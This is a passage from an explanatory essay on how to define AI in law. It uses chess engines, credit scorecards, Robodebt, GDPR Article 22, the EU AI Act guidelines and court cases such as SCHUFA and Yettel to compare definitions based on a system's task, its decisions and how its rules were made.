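Move A leads to the best position on the board, but only if the opponent blunders. The program therefore assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, which gives the last column, and it plays the move with the highest number there. That is B. In symbols, the value of the position is

max(min(5, −4), min(1, 2), min(0, 3)) = max(−4, 1, 0) = 1

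This method is called minimax because the program maximises over its own moves and minimises over the opponent's. A deeper search alternates these two steps. A shortcut called alpha-beta search lets the program skip some of the work. Once it has calculated that B guarantees +1 and found that one reply to C leads to 0, it needn't examine the other reply, because C can guarantee at most 0.

Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, uses alpha-beta search. Until 2020 it scored positions with a formula based on chess concepts that experts had written down, which the developers tuned by testing. On 6 August 2020 they added a second way of scoring positions, a neural network, which is a large formula with weights that a computer adjusts from examples. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, they trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions searched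 to a moderate depth, so it learned to estimate roughly what a search would have found without doing the search. The same alpha-beta search could use either kind of score.

The network took longer to calculate. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined over 50 million positions a second, about half as many as the old one. It still played better. A gain of 100 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength, means an expected score of about 64% against the older version, counting a draw as half a win. The developers found that Stockfish 12, the first official release with the network, won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against its predecessor. They removed the hand-written formula in Stockfish 16.1 but kept the search, and Stockfish 18 can examine more than 500 million positions a second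 on the fastest hardware.

All these versions take a chess position and return a move, so a definition by task has to classify them alike, despite the change from expert-written scores to learned ones. That change doesn't matter to someone who only wants a strong opponent, but it does to someone who wants to know why the program scores one position above another. The old formula had a term for king safety that a person could look up, whereas nobody wrote the network's weights.

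Defining AI by method also has an awkward result. If only programs that learn are AI, then Stockfish became AI on 6 August 2020, although it could already beat every human player. The European Commission comes close to accepting this result, since its guidelines on the AI Act give a minimax chess program with hand-written scoring as an example of software outside the law's definition.

### "It's only doing arithmetic"

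People who refuse to call the loan program AI often say it isn't really deciding anything, only adding up numbers. Nardo (2023), in *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, argues that remarks of this form usually fail because a dull description, such as "predicting the next word", need not rule out an impressive one, such as "writing poetry".

Nardo's criterion uses the idea of reduction from computer science. One task reduces to another if any machine that does the second can be used to do the first with little extra work. Nardo holds that if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which one the machine is really doing. A route-finding app only lights up pixels on a phone, but a person who can see those pixels can find their way with hardly any further effort, and that is all anyone means by saying the app finds routes. Lower-level descriptions such as "multiplying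 matrices" are interpretations too. The machine contains only changing voltages, and calling them matrix multiplication already begins to describe the machine by what people can use it for.

The bank's program only adds up weighted facts, but it is also true that it decides on loans, because turning the program's total into a decision takes almost no work. The bank just compares the total with the cut-off.

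But Nardo's argument doesn't show that the program is intelligent. A commenter on the post noted that people once thought chess would require general strategic thinking, and found it sensible to say that a chess program isn't really thinking strategically, just running a chess algorithm. Another replied that nobody claims chess programs think strategically, and that it would be silly to say they don't really play chess. Nardo's own criterion can settle this exchange. Nobody can use Stockfish to plan an election campaign, so strategic thinking doesn't reduce to playing chess, and a machine may play chess without thinking strategically. In the same way, a loan officer's general intelligence doesn't reduce to deciding on loans.

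Saying that language models "just" predict the next word can also mislead people. *Against LLM Reductionism* finds some truth in the statement but objects to conclusions people draw from it, such as that the models can only repeat what they have memorised. Knowing that a model was trained to predict text doesn't tell us how it calculates its predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this with evolution, which shaped human brains for reproduction yet produced monks who take vows of celibacy. People can therefore underrate a system when it is described by its mechanism and overrate it when it is described by its task.

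Other commenters objected that two tasks rarely reduce to each other exactly. They may match in ordinary conditions but differ in unusual ones, where a description of the mechanism predicts the machine's behaviour better than a description of the task does. Nardo largely accepted this, and replied that "the machine does X" becomes more true as the range of conditions in which it does X grows. For example, a scorecard can stand in for a loan officer while new applicants resemble past borrowers. But if the town's largest employer announces that it is closing, an officer who reads the newspaper will stop being reassured by an applicant's ten years in a job there, while the scorecard will keep adding the same points for them until somebody refits it.

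## Automated decisions, with and without AI

A refusal letter from a bank matters to the person who receives it whether or not the program behind it is intelligent. Many laws therefore focus on the decision rather than the technique. An automated decision is one that a program's output wholly or largely determines, and that a person would otherwise have had to make. The software that produces the output is an automated decision system.

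This definition depends on how people use a program's output, not on how the program produces it, so the same program can automate decisions in one organisation and not in another. If a bank sends refusal letters straight from its scorecard, it has automated its decisions. A second bank using the same scorecard would not have done so if it gave the score to a loan officer who also read the applicant's bank statements, telephoned the employer and overruled the score in one case out of six.

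Making decisions automatically is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being AI. The telephone company's billing program decides what each customer owes, using hand-written rules that few people would call AI. A neural network trained on thousands of X-rays to mark suspicious patches is AI by nearly any definition, but it makes no decisions if a radiologist examines every image and makes the diagnosis.

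The vague part of the definition is "largely settles". If a loan officer confirms 99 of every 100 recommendations, the officer may be approving them without thought, or the program may be good. We can't tell which from the rate of agreement. Inserting some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many the officer catches would be more informative.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision more narrowly, as "a decision about a person taken by technical means without meaningful human involvement". An airline that flies whatever plan its scheduling software produces has automated a decision, but not one about a person, and most laws on automated decisions wouldn't apply to it.

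### Robodebt

The Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt did great damage with simple arithmetic. Australia pays unemployment and some other benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on the person's income in that fortnight. From 2015 the government searched for overpayments by comparing the income people had declared with yearly earnings from the tax office. If the figures disagreed and the person didn't supply payslips to explain why, the scheme spread the yearly earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and recalculated the benefit from the average.

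Take someone who earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and claimed benefits in the other 13, when they earned nothing. Since 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000, the program treated them as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. The size of the resulting bill depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified rule, a person with no income might get A$500 a fortnight and lose 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100:

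benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (income − 100), for incomes from 100 to 1,100

This person was entitled to A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights without work and received exactly that, A$6,500 in total. For an income of A$1,000, the formula gives only A$50 a fortnight, or A$650 in total. The program would therefore demand A$5,850 from someone who owed nothing.

A person who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and hid it while claiming the full benefit for 13 fortnights, would owe the same A$5,850. Both people have yearly earnings of A$26,000, so no method that uses only that figure, including a neural network, can reliably distinguish the honest claimant from the dishonest one. Payslips showed what each person earned each fortnight, and before Robodebt government officers had often contacted employers to look for this information. Robodebt left claimants to find the payslips, which might be several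 years old.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how this had happened. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging. Prime Minister Albanese's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quoted the inquiry's conclusion that people were traumatised "on the off-chance they might owe money".

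The inquiry found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In her preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". She was more startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public, including how little interest officials had taken in whether it was legal. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the legislation.

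The averaging step did not learn from data or search among alternatives, so the program belongs in the same category as the telephone company's billing software. Requiring somebody to show that each debt was lawful and supported by evidence would have exposed the fault at once, whereas a rule that developers must check their training data would not have applied, because there was none. Two of the inquiry's 57 recommendations accordingly concerned automation in general. They asked the government to consider creating a consistent legal framework for it and a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

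### Who made the decision?

The European Union already had a law of this kind in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The regulation never mentions AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their case and contest the decision.

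A bank that has an employee sign every refusal may still be making decisions based "solely" on automation. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* warns that routine approval of a program's recommendations is unlikely to be enough human involvement. The reviewer needs the information, authority and ability to depart from them.

A harder problem arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a score estimating how likely an applicant was to repay, and the lender refused the loan. According to Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, when the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation, the agency disclosed the score and its general method, but not the underlying data or the weights. It added that only its client had made a decision.

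If that defence had succeeded, the applicant would have had nobody to ask. The lender had made the decision without knowing the score's weights, and the agency, which knew how the score worked, claimed it hadn't decided anything. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 (case C-634/21) by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The Court didn't need to determine whether the formula behind the score was AI or ordinary statistics.

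Regulators have since applied Article 22 to other kinds of software, again without settling whether it counts as AI. National Law Review describes a large fine on an online platform whose system deactivated people's accounts when it flagged them for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Nobody at the company assessed the cases, and 171 people complained. The company can still appeal. Rijo connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine on Uber, which may be the same case.

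It is also unclear how serious an effect has to be. In a case that reached the Court of Justice in 2025, a consumer association is suing an online shop that automatically withholds options such as "buy now, pay later" from customers with poor credit ratings. According to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025), the judges must rule on whether this is an automated decision under the GDPR. Customers can still buy the goods by paying at once, so the harm is smaller than losing a loan or a livelihood.

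### Spreadsheets and calculators

California's rules went through several drafts to settle how much of a decision a program must make before the rules cover it. In 2023 the state's privacy agency, CPPA, proposed to regulate any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", according to National Law Review's *California’s privacy regulator had busy November*. That would have covered almost any office software. CPPA (2024) proposed a narrower rule that still covered a score that a human reviewer used as a "primary factor" in a significant decision about someone.

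In public comments to the CPPA, one objector argued that the agency was no longer describing automated decisions, because if software only informs a manager's choice of which employees get a bonus, the manager still decides. This is a reasonable point about the word "automated", but it assumes that the manager does more than copy the program's answer.

The agency's board approved the final rules in July 2025. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated decision making under the microscope* (2025) quotes the rules' definition, which covers any computing technology that handles personal information and replaces human decisions fully or "substantially". Human involvement counts only if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Some commenters asked the agency to put AI back into the definition. It refused,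 and CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* explains that the rules already apply to automated decisions whether or not the technology uses AI.

The CCPA rules exempt calculators, spreadsheets, web hosting and spellchecking, but only if they "do not replace human decisionmaking", according to Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA risk assessment and automated decision making technology regulations*. The exemption is strictly redundant, because a tool that doesn't replace human decisions is already outside the definition, but it reassures businesses that they needn't report every use of a spreadsheet. In an example from an earlier CPPA draft, a company that used spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss was using automated decision-making, however simple the formulas.

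Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019 and binds federal departments, has a wider scope. It covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, and it lists rule-based systems and regression alongside neural networks. To keep this wide scope manageable, the directive bases departments' duties on the consequences of each system. Departments complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, ranging from brief, easily reversed effects to permanent ones. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

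If each of these rules applied to the lender, they would differ in how they treat three uses of a credit agency's score.

| Rule | The score alone triggers a refusal | An officer relies mainly on the score | An officer treats the score as a minor factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Covered | Covered if the officer "draws strongly" on it | Probably not covered |
| California's 2024 draft | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
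| California's final rules | Covered | Covered only if the officer's review is too thin to count as human involvement | Not covered |
| Canada's directive | Covered | Covered | Covered |

All four rules cover the bank that sends out refusals automatically, whether or not its scorecard is AI. They differ on the cases in the middle column, where a person takes part but the program does most of the assessment.

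New York City had less success with a broad definition. A 2018 local law set up a task force to recommend how the city should oversee its automated decision systems. The law defined these as computerised algorithms that agencies use "to make or assist in making decisions". City officials worried that this definition covered everyday tools such as spreadsheet formulas, and the task force spent much of its time discussing which systems should count. Two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the city council in April 2019 that the city still hadn't given them information about the systems it used. The final report, in November 2019, made general recommendations but didn't evaluate any particular system.

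The officials were right that the definition covered spreadsheets, but that alone didn't make it wrong, because a spreadsheet can determine who loses a job or a benefit. The city lacked a way to set aside the thousands of trivial formulas and look at the few that mattered. Canada does this with its impact levels. New York's own 2021 law on hiring software did it with an exemption much like California's, which excludes spreadsheets and calculators unless they automate or substantially help to make decisions that materially affect people.

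### A telephone bill before the Court of Justice

Yettel, a Bulgarian telecoms company, sued a customer who hadn't paid his bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that he argued in his defence that the company's automatic calculation of fees is an automated decision-making system under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. In November 2024 the court in Sofia sent 17 questions to the Court of Justice as case C-806/24.

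In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the Sofia court refers to "automated decisions (invoices)". It asks whether a customer has the right to know which algorithm calculated an invoice and what information went into it, and whether a judge can demand the source code. It also asks whether lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must take part when a company uses such a system.

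Several of the other questions are about ordinary contract law. Yettel wanted compensation because the contract ended early, and calculated it from the standard monthly fee, although the customer had agreed to a lower promotional fee. If the standard fee were €15 and the promotional fee €10, three months' compensation would be €45 by the company's method and €30 by the customer's. That difference is easy to explain. Examining the source code wouldn't resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which method the contract allows.

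Article 86 is a poor basis for the customer's defence. It gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation takes a significant decision about them using the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems. For an automatic bill to qualify, the billing program would have to meet the Act's definition of AI and have one of the purposes the Act lists as high-risk, which don't include calculating telephone charges. In its questions, the Sofia court doesn't separate the role of an output from the technique that produced it.

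As of October 2026, the Court of Justice doesn't appear to have ruled on C-806/24. In December 2025, it rejected a second set of questions from the same dispute as "manifestly inadmissible" because the Sofia court hadn't supplied enough information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). That order doesn't answer the original questions.

In a dispute between two insurers (case C-245/25), the same Sofia court has also asked about software that helps an expert witness. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), the program simulates a road accident from data that the expert enters. Such a simulation may need only equations of motion. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* reproduces the first of the court's ten questions, which is whether "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes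 or uses elements of artificial intelligence". Because of the "or", that wording would cover both the billing program and a calculator.

EU Law Radar lists the case as pending and doubts that the software fits the high-risk category for courts. That category covers systems used by judicial authorities, or on their behalf, to interpret facts and law, and an expert witness is not a judicial authority. EU Law Radar suggests borrowing the reasoning from SCHUFA instead and asking whether the court draws strongly on an output that neither the judge nor the expert produced. This is a better question. The expert says he checked the program's calculations against his own knowledge, and the judge needs to know how thorough that check was, whether or not the program contains AI.

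Smith (2026) argues in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither case can succeed under Article 86 yet, and that both have structural problems besides timing. The cases still show why people try to have ordinary software labelled as AI. A customer who wants to know how a company calculated his bill will use whichever law seems to entitle him to an explanation.

### Should the definition of AI be wider?

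Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, raised this problem while EU governments were still negotiating the AI Act. Her March 2022 Wired article, *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*, criticised a draft that narrowed the European Commission's original definition, which had covered rule-based and statistical methods as well as machine learning.

Bryson predicted that a narrow definition would give companies two bad incentives. A company that wanted the prestige and investment that come with AI could choose the most complicated and obscure system available, even if a simpler one would do the job. A company that wanted to avoid oversight could write its rules by hand. Programmers can put harmful or corrupt instructions into ordinary software, through malice or carelessness, and the narrower draft would exempt that software from the Act's special checks.

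Robodebt supports her second point, since its developers needed nothing more advanced than division. But her conclusion that AI should be defined broadly doesn't follow if another law can cover such systems. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to both hand-written and learned rules, so a bank can't escape it by replacing its scorecard with a program like X-MATE, which assesses mortgages using hand-written rules. A legislature can regulate the billing program, the scorecard and Robodebt as automated decision systems and define "AI" more narrowly.

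This reply is convincing about which programs a law can cover, but weaker on what the law then requires. Article 22 mainly gives rights to the person affected by a decision, who has to notice it and object. The AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to test and document them before anyone uses them. Many people who received Robodebt letters paid without objecting, so a right to object would have protected them less than a check beforehand. Canada's directive shows that a government can require such checks for automated decisions without calling the software AI, although Canada has so far done this only for its own departments.

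Some software also has serious effects without deciding anything about an individual. An airline's scheduling software may drop the only daily flight to a remote town, and a feed recommender may change what millions of people read. Laws on automated decisions would mostly not cover these cases. Widening the definition of AI wouldn't be enough to regulate them either, because the AI Act attaches most of its duties to listed uses. A legislature that wants to protect the town's air service would do better to regulate air services directly.

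### Learned predictions about people

A law about all automated decisions can also seem too broad because some of them deserve more suspicion than others. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) singles out systems that use machine learning to predict something about an individual's future, where somebody uses the prediction to decide what happens to that individual. Examples include programs that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a student will drop out. Barocas, who had served on New York's task force, co-wrote the paper.

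The billing program fails all three conditions, and so does Robodebt, which misstated people's past income. The spam filter learns, but it classifies messages rather than predicting anyone's future. The credit scorecard meets the second and third conditions, and also the first if estimating weights by logistic regression counts as machine learning.

Developers usually defend such systems on the grounds that they are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reply with seven objections, which they check against eight real systems:

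- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court that predicts which defendants will miss a hearing might jail them, when a text message would have got many of them there.
- Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they predict a proxy. Arrests, for example, stand in for crimes.
- The training data may not match the people the system will judge. A lender knows who repaid only among the applicants it accepted.
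- Social outcomes are hard to predict at all, because much depends on events that haven't happened yet.
- Differences in how well the system works for different groups often have causes that no adjustment to the algorithm can remove.
- People have little chance to contest a prediction about something they haven't done.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score, which makes the score less informative.

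Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the objections are serious enough to put the burden of proof on the developer, who should have to answer them before anyone uses the system. They don't claim that every such system must be illegitimate. Accuracy on past data isn't a sufficient answer, because it doesn't address most of the objections.

Several of these objections don't depend on machine learning. X-MATE also graded people's risk of default, and an applicant would have found its forecast as hard to contest as a scorecard's. A loan officer's hunch is a prediction too, and may well be less accurate. The best reason for singling out learned systems is that their developers may only be able to say that a weight improved the predictions, whereas the people who wrote X-MATE's rules could say why each one was there, and an applicant could dispute the reason. This complaint applies much less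 to a simple scorecard than to a model with millions of weights.

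## Defining AI by how the program's rules were made

Two lenders might use programs that both take 13 points off an applicant's score for one late payment. A manager at the first lender chose the number because it seemed about right, while a computer at the second estimated it from the records of past borrowers. Many people would call only the second program AI, because nobody wrote its rule.

This definition counts a program as AI if a machine used data to derive at least part of the program's mapping from inputs to outputs. If people wrote the whole mapping, the program is ordinary software. Under this test, the billing program is ordinary software and the spam filter is AI, and applying it doesn't require a definition of intelligence.

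### The definition in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a version of this test. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after its release, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system must have an explicit or implicit objective, and its outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

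The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements, most of which do little to exclude ordinary software. The billing program runs on a machine, its implicit objective is to get the bills right, and its decisions about what customers owe affect their bank balances. It doesn't adapt, but the word "may" in the definition makes adapting optional.

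The Commission describes an autonomous system as one whose output no human has "explicitly and exactly specified", which might seem to exclude the billing program. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, a 2026 paper by Poretschkin and Naeven of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, discusses two readings of this phrase. If it excludes software whose rules people wrote, autonomy is nearly the same as inference. If it doesn't, autonomy only means automation, which the billing program has. Either way, inference has to be the test that separates AI from other software.

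The Act gives "infers" a special meaning. Statisticians use the word for drawing conclusions about a population from a sample, while engineers use it for running a trained model. In recital 12, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, it covers both obtaining outputs and deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The Commission links the phrase "infers how to" to the stage when developers build the system. A spam filter whose weights never change in use therefore infers in the legal sense, because a learning algorithm derived those weights beforehand.

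Recital 12 also complicates this test of where the rules came from. It names two families of techniques that allow a system to infer: machine learning, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. But it also excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Expert systems are knowledge-based, yet people usually write their rules. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, calls this a contradiction, and it seems to be one.

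In *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) try to remove the conflict by stressing the word "how". They imagine several programs that decide asylum claims. One has learned from data how to decide, so it is AI. Another applies rules that people wrote, so it isn't AI however complicated its logic is, and neither is a compiler. A third would use logic to work out how to decide claims and then apply that method. It would count as AI, but Hermanns and colleagues doubt that such a program can exist, and the logicians they informally consulted didn't support the idea either.

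This interpretation is clear, but it leaves almost no programs in the logic-based family, and legislators presumably meant that family to cover some. Hermanns and colleagues allow that elaborate expert systems might be an exception, but leave that question to later legal interpretation.

Earlier drafts of the Act were more specific. In 2021 the Commission proposed an annex that listed AI techniques by name, including machine learning, general statistical methods and optimisation. Both the scorecard and the airline scheduler would have qualified. Poretschkin says critics objected mainly because the list would have covered a lot of conventional software. A compromise draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, replaced the annex with two recitals and named logistic regression as a machine learning technique. The final Act has neither the list nor that mention, which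 reopened the question of whether these techniques count as AI.

Other countries have similar difficulties. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and found that most official definitions are based on wording from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and that the ambiguities in that wording have spread with it.

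### Four kinds of excluded software

The European Commission adopted its guidelines on 29 July 2025, after publishing a draft that February. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission describes four groups of software that may fall outside the definition even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner":

- **Aids to mathematical optimisation** (paragraphs 42 to 45), such as a learned model that speeds up a physics-based weather simulation or helps to share out a satellite's bandwidth.
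- **Basic data processing** (46 and 47), such as an ordinary spreadsheet, a sales dashboard or a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month.
- **Classical heuristics** (48), which are rule-of-thumb methods for finding good solutions when an exact one would take too long. The example is a chess program that uses minimax and a hand-written scoring formula.
- **Simple prediction** (49 to 51), such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

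The billing program is basic data processing, which further weakens the case of the customer who invoked the AI Act against Yettel. Several of the other programs are harder to classify because the Commission's exclusions conflict with other parts of the same document.

Paragraph 48 excludes the chess program, although it seems to be a good example of the techniques that paragraph 39 counts as AI. Paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among logic- and knowledge-based techniques, and the program searches through possible moves and scores the results with a formula that encodes human knowledge of chess. Paragraph 48 gives the reason that classical heuristics apply predefined rules and may adapt less well than systems that learn from experience, but this is equally true of the expert systems that paragraph 39 includes.

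The airline scheduler raises the same problem. Paragraph 39 includes it as an optimisation method, but under paragraph 42 "traditional, well established optimisation methods" seem to count only as basic data processing, and airlines have used linear programming for decades.

The Commission uses medical expert systems as examples of both AI and non-AI software. In paragraph 39, early systems that diagnosed patients from the encoded knowledge of doctors are a prominent example of AI. In paragraph 55, "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" are an example of software that can't cope with an environment as complex as a self-driving car's. The two paragraphs don't strictly contradict each other, because the word "certain" leaves room for some medical expert systems to be AI and others not. But the Commission doesn't describe the difference, so a company with 400 hand-written rules linking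 symptoms to diseases can't tell whether its system is AI.

Based on the February draft, Data Protection Report suspected that the European Commission was really sorting programs by complexity, with basic rules outside the definition and complex ones inside it, whoever wrote them. The final text supports this suspicion. Near the end, the Commission distinguishes AI by its ability to "handle complex relationships and patterns in data", and credits both learned patterns and expert-defined rules with that ability. The Commission doesn't indicate how complex the rules must be, and by its standard a telephone billing program might eventually become AI if its tariff gained enough special discounts.

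### Is logistic regression covered?

Paragraph 42 matters most to lenders. It excludes systems used to improve optimisation or to "accelerate and approximate" established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". This could mean that regression itself is outside the definition, or that only tools that assist it are, such as a program that finds a regression's weights faster.

The broader exclusion has some support in the next sentence, where the Commission says that "those models" can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing. It adds that many years of established use could be a sign of this, and regression has been used for a long time. Data Protection Report read the draft as making this broader exclusion and expected the financial industry to welcome it.

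The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued for the narrower exclusion. Its response to the draft guidelines, *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), points to paragraph 45, which contrasts adjustments that make a system run more efficiently with adjustments to its "decision making models". On this reading, a government that fits a logistic regression to decide who is eligible for public assistance is adjusting a decision-making model, so its system is covered. Regression is excluded only as an example of optimisation in the context of paragraph 42.

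ICCL also objects to the idea that a method can stop being AI because it has been used for a long time. One possible reason for the idea, according to Data Protection Report, is that the Act is aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet understand. But a lender learns little from its general experience with regression about a scorecard it fitted last month to new customers. Neural networks have existed since the 1950s, and nobody proposes to exclude them.

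ICCL and Poretschkin also point out that a model that can infer but doesn't transcend basic data processing should be impossible, because according to recital 12, a system's capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing". Poretschkin adds that computers fit both regressions and most machine learning models by optimisation, but that neither normally has anything to do with speeding up optimisation methods.

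The European Commission's spam filter example is another reason to prefer ICCL's interpretation. In paragraph 33, the Commission gives a filter trained on labelled emails as its first example of machine learning, and developers can build such a filter with logistic regression. If paragraph 42 excluded logistic regression, a filter built this way would be AI under paragraph 33 but not under paragraph 42. This contradiction does not arise if paragraph 42 excludes only aids to optimisation.

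### From a formula to a scorecard

The logistic formula given earlier, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), is easier to understand in terms of odds. If p is the probability of default, the odds of default are p / (1 − p), and the formula becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

Each fact about the applicant therefore adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by a fixed number.

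Suppose a lender uses only one fact, with x = 1 for applicants who have made a late payment and x = 0 for the rest. Among 100 past borrowers without a late payment, 5 defaulted, so their odds of default were 5/95, or about 0.053. Among 100 with a late payment, 20 defaulted, so their odds were 20/80, or 0.25. The fitted b₀ is ln(0.053), or about −2.94. The odds were 4.75 times as high for borrowers with a late payment, so b₁ is ln(4.75), or about 1.56. With more facts, the weights can't be calculated directly like this, and the computer has to adjust them step by step.

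In this example, a person decided that the program should consider late payments and what form their effect should take, but nobody decided how much they matter or even that they are a bad sign. If late payers in the records had defaulted less often than other people, b₁ would have been negative and the program would have favoured people who paid late.

Lenders usually convert the weights into whole points and reverse their sign, so a higher score means a safer applicant. Poretschkin opens with part of such a scorecard. A monthly income between 3,000 and 5,000 is worth −3 points, and one payment 30 to 59 days late is worth −13. An applicant who earns 4,000 a month and has one such late payment gets −3 + (−13) = −16 on those two items.

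In the scorecards that Poretschkin builds, every 20 points double the odds that the borrower will repay. An applicant whose combined score on the two items is −16 has 2^(−16/20), or about 0.57, times the odds of someone who gets zero on both. Odds of 14 to 1 would become about 8 to 1. The rest of the total comes from other facts about the applicant and a starting score of 600.

### Five levels of inference

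A program's rules needn't come wholly from people or wholly from data. Poretschkin sorts systems into five levels according to what the data determine.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: fixed mapping | Nothing, since people wrote the whole rule | The billing program |
| 1: fitted numbers | The weights in a formula whose form people chose | Logistic regression |
| 2: selection | Which of several listed alternatives the program uses | Logistic regression in which a computer also picks the facts from a list |
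| 3: construction | The structure of the rule itself | A decision tree, where a computer chooses the questions, their order and the cut-offs |
| 4: learned representation | The features in which the program describes its inputs | A language model |

At level 4, the system forms its own intermediate descriptions of the raw data instead of using features supplied by developers, such as "number of late payments". These descriptions are often hard for people to name.

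The levels are less separate than they look, because a procedure can move from one to another as its number of options grows. Imagine a computer that divides a scale from 0 to 100 into bands and may place the dividing lines only at whole numbers. A single line has 99 possible places, which a person could list, so Poretschkin would call this selection. With five lines, the same procedure becomes construction, because there are more than 71 million combinations, too many for a person to list.

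The levels measure only how far data shaped a program's rules, so a high level doesn't imply much intelligence. Level 3 includes programs that store old cases and treat a new one like its nearest neighbours, much as Chollet's imaginary table does.

Poretschkin concludes that level 0 is certainly outside the Act's definition and that levels 3 and 4 are inside it. Levels 1 and 2 are uncertain, and the answer for level 1 depends mostly on how one interprets paragraph 42. The conclusion about level 0 doesn't extend to expert systems, because the framework covers only systems that developers build from data. People write the rules of expert systems, but the Commission still counts these systems as AI.

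### Two scorecards with different histories

To see how the levels apply in practice, Poretschkin built two complete scorecards from public records of 150,000 borrowers, using 70% of the records for fitting and 30% for testing. Both scorecards used logistic regression and left out age and number of dependants for ethical reasons. A default meant being more than 90 days late with a payment.

Scorecard developers first sort each fact into bands, such as incomes from 3,000 to 5,000, a step called binning. They then give each band a number called its weight of evidence:

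weight of evidence = ln(share of all good borrowers in the band / share of all defaulters in the band)

In one preliminary table, the lowest income band contained about 13.1% of the people who repaid and 17.6% of those who defaulted. Its weight of evidence is ln(13.1/17.6), or about −0.30, which is negative because the band is riskier than average. The logistic regression then uses each band's weight of evidence in place of the raw incomes.

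In the semi-automated workflow, a decision tree placed the edges of the bands. It looked for cuts that separated defaulters from other borrowers as cleanly as possible, and it measured how mixed a group was by its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each outcome in the group. A group of 100 borrowers of whom 50 defaulted has an entropy of 1, the highest possible for two outcomes. If a cut divides them into two groups of 50, with 40 defaulters in one and 10 in the other, each group has an entropy of about 0.72, so the cut reduces the average by 0.28. A cut that left 25 defaulters on each side would not reduce the average, so the program would not use it. People still set limits. Every band had to contain at least 5% of borrowers, for instance, and with a few exceptions the risk had to rise or fall steadily from band to band.

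A computer also chose which facts to use. At each step it added the one that improved the predictions most, and it stopped when the gain in its measure of accuracy fell below 0.002.

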